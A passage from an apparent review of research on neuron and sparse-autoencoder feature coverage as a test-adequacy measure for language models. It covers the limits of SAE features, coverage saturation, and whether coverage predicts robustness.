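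This partly answers the objection, since the units are easier to interpret. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden mixing and redundancy among these features too. The features also depend on the autoencoder. When Bohacek and colleagues compared two autoencoders trained on different models, the results agreed by theme but not feature by feature, because one split the same subject into finer features, which recreates the problem of split neurons. *Less is Enough* (2026) generates data to cover features relevant to a task. It proves that its coverage measure is exact, but only because it defines coverage by the features its autoencoder detects.

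Coverage can also saturate in language models. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), a reference set of prompts activated over 99% of the features at least once in each of several autoencoders for a model's first layer. Autoencoders for deeper layers had lower coverage with similar numbers of prompts.

Activating a feature is also different from testing an ability. Bohacek and colleagues warn that "Concept Activation Is Not Capability", and they measure performance separately, using the benchmark's own scores. A feature associated with low scores may simply appear in harder questions. Their method cannot find concepts that the model never learned, which is where a distribution shift may do the most damage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that a feature can be useful in an application without establishing what the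 original model computes, so a test that covers the feature may not have exercised a particular mechanism.

### The claims about models and training

Researchers have tested two of the four claims about coverage on language models. They have directly tested whether test suites with higher coverage find more failures, and partly tested whether unusual activations signal a wrong answer. None of these studies tests whether language models with higher coverage are more robust, or whether training a language model for coverage makes it more robust.

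The published coverage figures can't show whether coverage predicts robustness in language models. On the classification tasks at a threshold of 0.75, Ren and colleagues measured coverage of 83.0% for BERT, 70.1% for T5 and 37.1% for Llama-2, but these models also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could affect their robustness. Zhou and colleagues used a different threshold for each model, so their coverage figures can't be compared across models.

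For training, *Less is Enough* comes nearest, because it uses feature coverage to make training data more diverse.
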